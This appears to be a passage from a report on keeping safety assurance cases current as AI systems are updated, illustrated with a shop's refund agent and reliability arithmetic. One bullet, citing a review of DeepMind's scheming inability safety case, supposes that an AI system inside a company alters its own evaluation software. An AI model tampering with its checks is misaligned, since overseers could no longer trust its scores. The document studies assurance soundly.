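The refund agent can tolerate very little misrouting. Testing puts an upper bound of 1.9% on its failure rate, and the limit is 2%. If every conversation that reaches an untested configuration fails, the agent exceeds the limit once about 1 conversation in 1,000 is misrouted. If staff had tested the other configuration and shown that it fails at most 10% of the time, the agent could tolerate misrouting in about 1.2% of conversations.

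The shop can use the same method to work out how quickly it must respond. Suppose the policy claim is about the average over a 30-day month, and the provider switches every customer to a model that misstates the policy in 10% of conversations. With a bound of 1.9% on the tested version, the monthly average could exceed 2% after about nine hours. With a bound of 1%, the shop would have a little over three days.

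That time has to cover noticing the change, deciding what to do and doing it. Srivastava's similar standard for detecting harm requires that a named owner be able to act before the consequences exceed what the organisation will tolerate. When Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored commercial services, they counted a change only if it had lasted four days, which would be too slow in both cases. The shop would have to hand refund questions to staff at the first alarm and accept some false alarms.

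*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will behave, describes a monitor that compares predictions with events. A mismatch could come from a poor model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and its size doesn't show which. An operator therefore needs a safe way to respond to an alarm before anyone knows its cause.

### How each method corrects the other

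With change control, testers can see what to rerun and which version each result describes. Programmers have long used *make*, a tool that rebuilds a file when the files it depends on are newer. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) applied the idea to safety arguments, with an example from the car industry. Engineers add version information to the argument, and a program highlights evidence that a later change has made suspect. The engineers then decide whether the evidence still holds.

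Tests can reveal dependencies that are missing from the record. Suppose an engineer updates the order lookup tool, and it now gives a delivery date as "03/04" instead of "3 April". The record lists only delivery questions as depending on this tool, so staff retest those and add a few refund cases as a check. In one refund case, the agent reads the date as 4 March and refuses a refund the customer is owed. Staff correct the record, then look for other evidence that relies on delivery dates, such as the tests of warranty questions.

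*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update that keeps to the agreed interface may need only local checks, while one that changes how the system's parts divide up the work may invalidate several claims. The date example shows how hard this is to judge. The field still has the same name and contains text, so an automatic interface check could pass even though the meaning has become ambiguous. The paper calls for principled rules for such decisions, but researchers have yet to develop these rules.

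The two methods are much less useful as checks on each other if one AI system does both jobs. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and people who manage the changes. These assumptions weaken when AI tools write the code, choose or summarise the evidence, and work faster than people can update the case. If one coding agent edits the order tool, updates the list of dependencies and writes the new tests, a single misunderstanding about dates can affect all three, and the tests will still pass. The shop should have someone else write the expected answers from the refund policy and the original order.

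### The continuous-evolution pattern

A safety case *pattern* is a reusable piece of argument that a team fills in for its own system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from January 2026, offers a "continuous-evolution" pattern for systems whose models, data and tools keep changing. The team maintains one case through successive updates. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and four kinds of support go under it:

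| Support in the pattern | For the refund agent's new model |
|---|---|
| A formal change-control procedure governs the update | Impact analysis, review route and rehearsed rollback |
| The update causes no statistically significant loss on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or another system | Paired comparison on 1,000 cases |
| Safety indicators stay within limits fixed in advance | Weekly rate of confirmed policy mistakes in a random sample of live conversations |
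| An audit trail shows that people revalidated and approved the updated case | Dated approvals by the owner and the test lead |

The team labels each statement of the system's scope and controls with a version, so a reader can tell which release it covers. Each piece of evidence needs a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions.

The shop should set the stricter condition, as in its paired comparison, that any loss is smaller than the non-inferiority margin. The same paper uses this condition in another of its patterns, for systems without a reliable answer key.

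In the example structure, the change-control procedure supports the identity claim and the safety indicators support the response claim. The structure includes no direct evidence that the benchmarks represent actual use, so the shop would have to add some. Saying that the system "remains" acceptably safe also presupposes that it was acceptably safe before the update, so the first version needs a complete case of its own.

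Nobody has yet shown how well the pattern works over a long series of updates. The paper's case study applies a different pattern to an AI system that helps evaluate bids for government contracts.

### How far an old version's record supports its replacement

The same paper gives an example of reasoning from experience. People have used two earlier versions of a language model safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. Regulators accept similar arguments. French railway law, for instance, requires that a change leave safety at least as high as before.

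Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence such an argument justifies. Their measure is the probability that a system fails the next time somebody calls on it, and their typical example is a safety system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The assessor supplies three numbers:

- $p_A$, an upper limit on the old system's failure probability
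- α, the assessor's doubt about that limit
- *c*, the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that both beliefs are true is at least 90% − 1% = 89%, and in that case the new system also fails at most 0.1% of the time. The assessor knows nothing about the other 11%, so the worst assumption is that the system then always fails. Before any tests, the highest expected failure probability is

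$$(c-\alpha)\,p_A + \bigl(1-(c-\alpha)\bigr) = 0.89 \times 0.001 + 0.11 \approx 11.1\%$$

This is the misrouting formula with the assessor's doubt in place of the share of misrouted requests. An excellent record for the old system therefore can't make up for weak reasons to think the new one is no worse.

Tests of the new system reduce the worst case quickly. The table keeps the same belief about the old system and assumes that the new one passes every test:

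| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% |

These are expected values, so they can't be compared directly with the 95% upper bounds for the refund agent. Ten tests make such a difference because a system that always fails would not pass any of them. In the 90% row, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 10% of the time, which has more than a one-in-three chance of passing all ten tests.

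However many tests the new system passes, the worst case never falls below 0.1%. The assessor has said only that the old system is at least that good and that the new one is no worse, so both could be at exactly 0.1%. The worst case can fall below that if the assessor has reason to believe that the old system might have no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident of that and 90% confident in the replacement, 1,000 tests without a failure lower the worst case to 0.036%. An engineer might defend such a belief for the few lines of code that enforce the €200 limit, but not for a language model's replies.

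Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious shortcut can make an assessor overconfident. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about both, then update those about the new system after testing. These beliefs allow for some very high failure rates, which a few tests without failures almost rule out. But a new system that is no worse might instead have a moderately high failure rate, which the same tests could easily miss.

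In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1,000 per million demands. After the new system completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives it an expected rate of about 83 per million, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 138 per million. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the two figures are about 9 and 26.

The results depend on the requirements and operating environment staying the same, and on the tests being independent and representative of use. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, and they know of no case in which an assessor has quantified the confidence that a replacement is no worse than the system it replaces.

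They suggest several possible grounds for such confidence, such as the new version being the old one with an extra safety check. Even then, the assessor shouldn't be completely certain, because the added check might introduce a design fault. A component that is more reliable by its own specification can also make the whole system less reliable if the specification is wrong. Similarly, a model that scores better on general benchmarks may be worse at the shop's job.

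The shop can't use the table for its policy claim, because even a good agent will misstate the policy in some test conversations. The reasoning behind it still applies, so a year of good results from the old model is little evidence about the new one unless the paired comparison gives the shop reason to think the new one is no worse.

The same mathematics applies when the environment changes but the system does not. Littlewood and colleagues mention the navigation unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, wrongly assuming that conditions would be no more demanding. The shop makes a similar assumption if it opens in a second country and cites results from the first.

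### Whether the organisation can be trusted to maintain the case

Even a complete argument about a product leaves out the people who look after it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that product evidence can't by itself justify deploying AI that could cause severe harm. Apart from poor configuration management, it identifies three ways in which a case that has only such evidence can fail:

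- **The test equipment is unsound.** A fault in the evaluation software can produce wrong scores. An AI system that works inside the company might even alter that software, because it is code like any other.
- **Management gives way.** Commercial pressure can weaken oversight if nobody has the authority to veto a release.
- **Staff lack the skill or the culture.** The reviewers note that DeepMind called some of its own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and think that checks on competence should catch such problems before anyone uses the results as safety evidence.

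The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as an example of poor change control. A faulty update to a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company had already validated the product.

This objection is largely right, but change control can supply some of the missing evidence because its records also describe how the organisation behaves. The shop's records show how many unfiled changes the fingerprint checks found, how long staff took to answer alarms, and whether an approver has ever refused a release that a manager wanted. These records can't prove that the shop has a good safety culture, but if staff missed half of their alarm drills, the shop has no basis for its response claim.

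### Whether reassessment can keep up with releases

The external review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months for a single round of comments. A company that released a new version every week would need about 17 full-time reviewers to repeat that work for each release. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military systems that depend heavily on software, also concludes that certifying a system from scratch after every patch can't keep pace with weekly updates.

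The white paper proposes updating the existing assurance record. It describes a framework, the Evidential Tool Bus, that produces a timestamped record after each patch so that the authorities can see what changed and why. A register such as Srivastava's serves the same purpose.

Partial reassessment saves work only if the team can identify the affected evidence. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) calls for automatically identifying which claims and tests each change affects and which evidence the team can reuse. Otherwise, according to the paper, AI tools that write software faster will only lengthen the queue for assurance. A timestamp shows when a check ran, but not whether it was the right one. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update", and there is still little direct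 evidence that automatic recertification works for the continuously updated systems it surveys.

An organisation can also slow down, so that it changes a system only as often as it can reassess it. The shop, for example, shouldn't change the refund agent every week unless it can reassess it that often. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* proposes that an AI agent's authority to change or release software should depend on the current state of the assurance evidence and on how much harm a mistake could do. Under this rule, an agent at the shop could propose a prompt edit while test results were out of date, but could not release it.

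### Whether a well-kept case makes decisions better

A tidy assurance case may make people too confident. If every box has a recent test report, a manager may stop asking whether the boxes cover the right risks. Srivastava says that a record which satisfies his own framework's rules "is not thereby safe". The external reviewers similarly say that a safety case promotes understanding only in an organisation that uses it to learn about risks. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind's case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

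One recommendation is that reviewers try to show that the system is *not* safe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. For the refund agent, a reviewer might argue that customers receive wrong answers far more often than the claimed 2%, because the test included only people who write in English. Staff would then have to narrow the claim or collect the missing evidence. The external review found several gaps of this kind in DeepMind's case, which is some evidence that hostile review exposes weak arguments, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions are better.

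Evidence that assurance cases improve decisions or outcomes is lacking. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on applying such cases to ethical questions, calls the evidence on their benefits inconclusive and gives two reasons, taken from work by Sujan and Habli. Organisations mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents to compare. Methods of preparing the cases also vary widely between industries. More recent proposals haven't supplied the missing evidence. Srivastava doesn't claim that his framework improves decisions, and leaves seven hypotheses for others to test.

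The shop could study this more easily than a nuclear operator, because wrong answers about refunds are common and easy to count. It could show approvers 40 past releases whose results it knows but they don't. For half of the releases, chosen at random, the approvers would see the full assurance case, and for the other half only the test report. Staff would then compare how often the approvers accepted a bad release or rejected a good one in each group. With 40 releases the study could detect only a large difference, but it would measure the quality of decisions directly.
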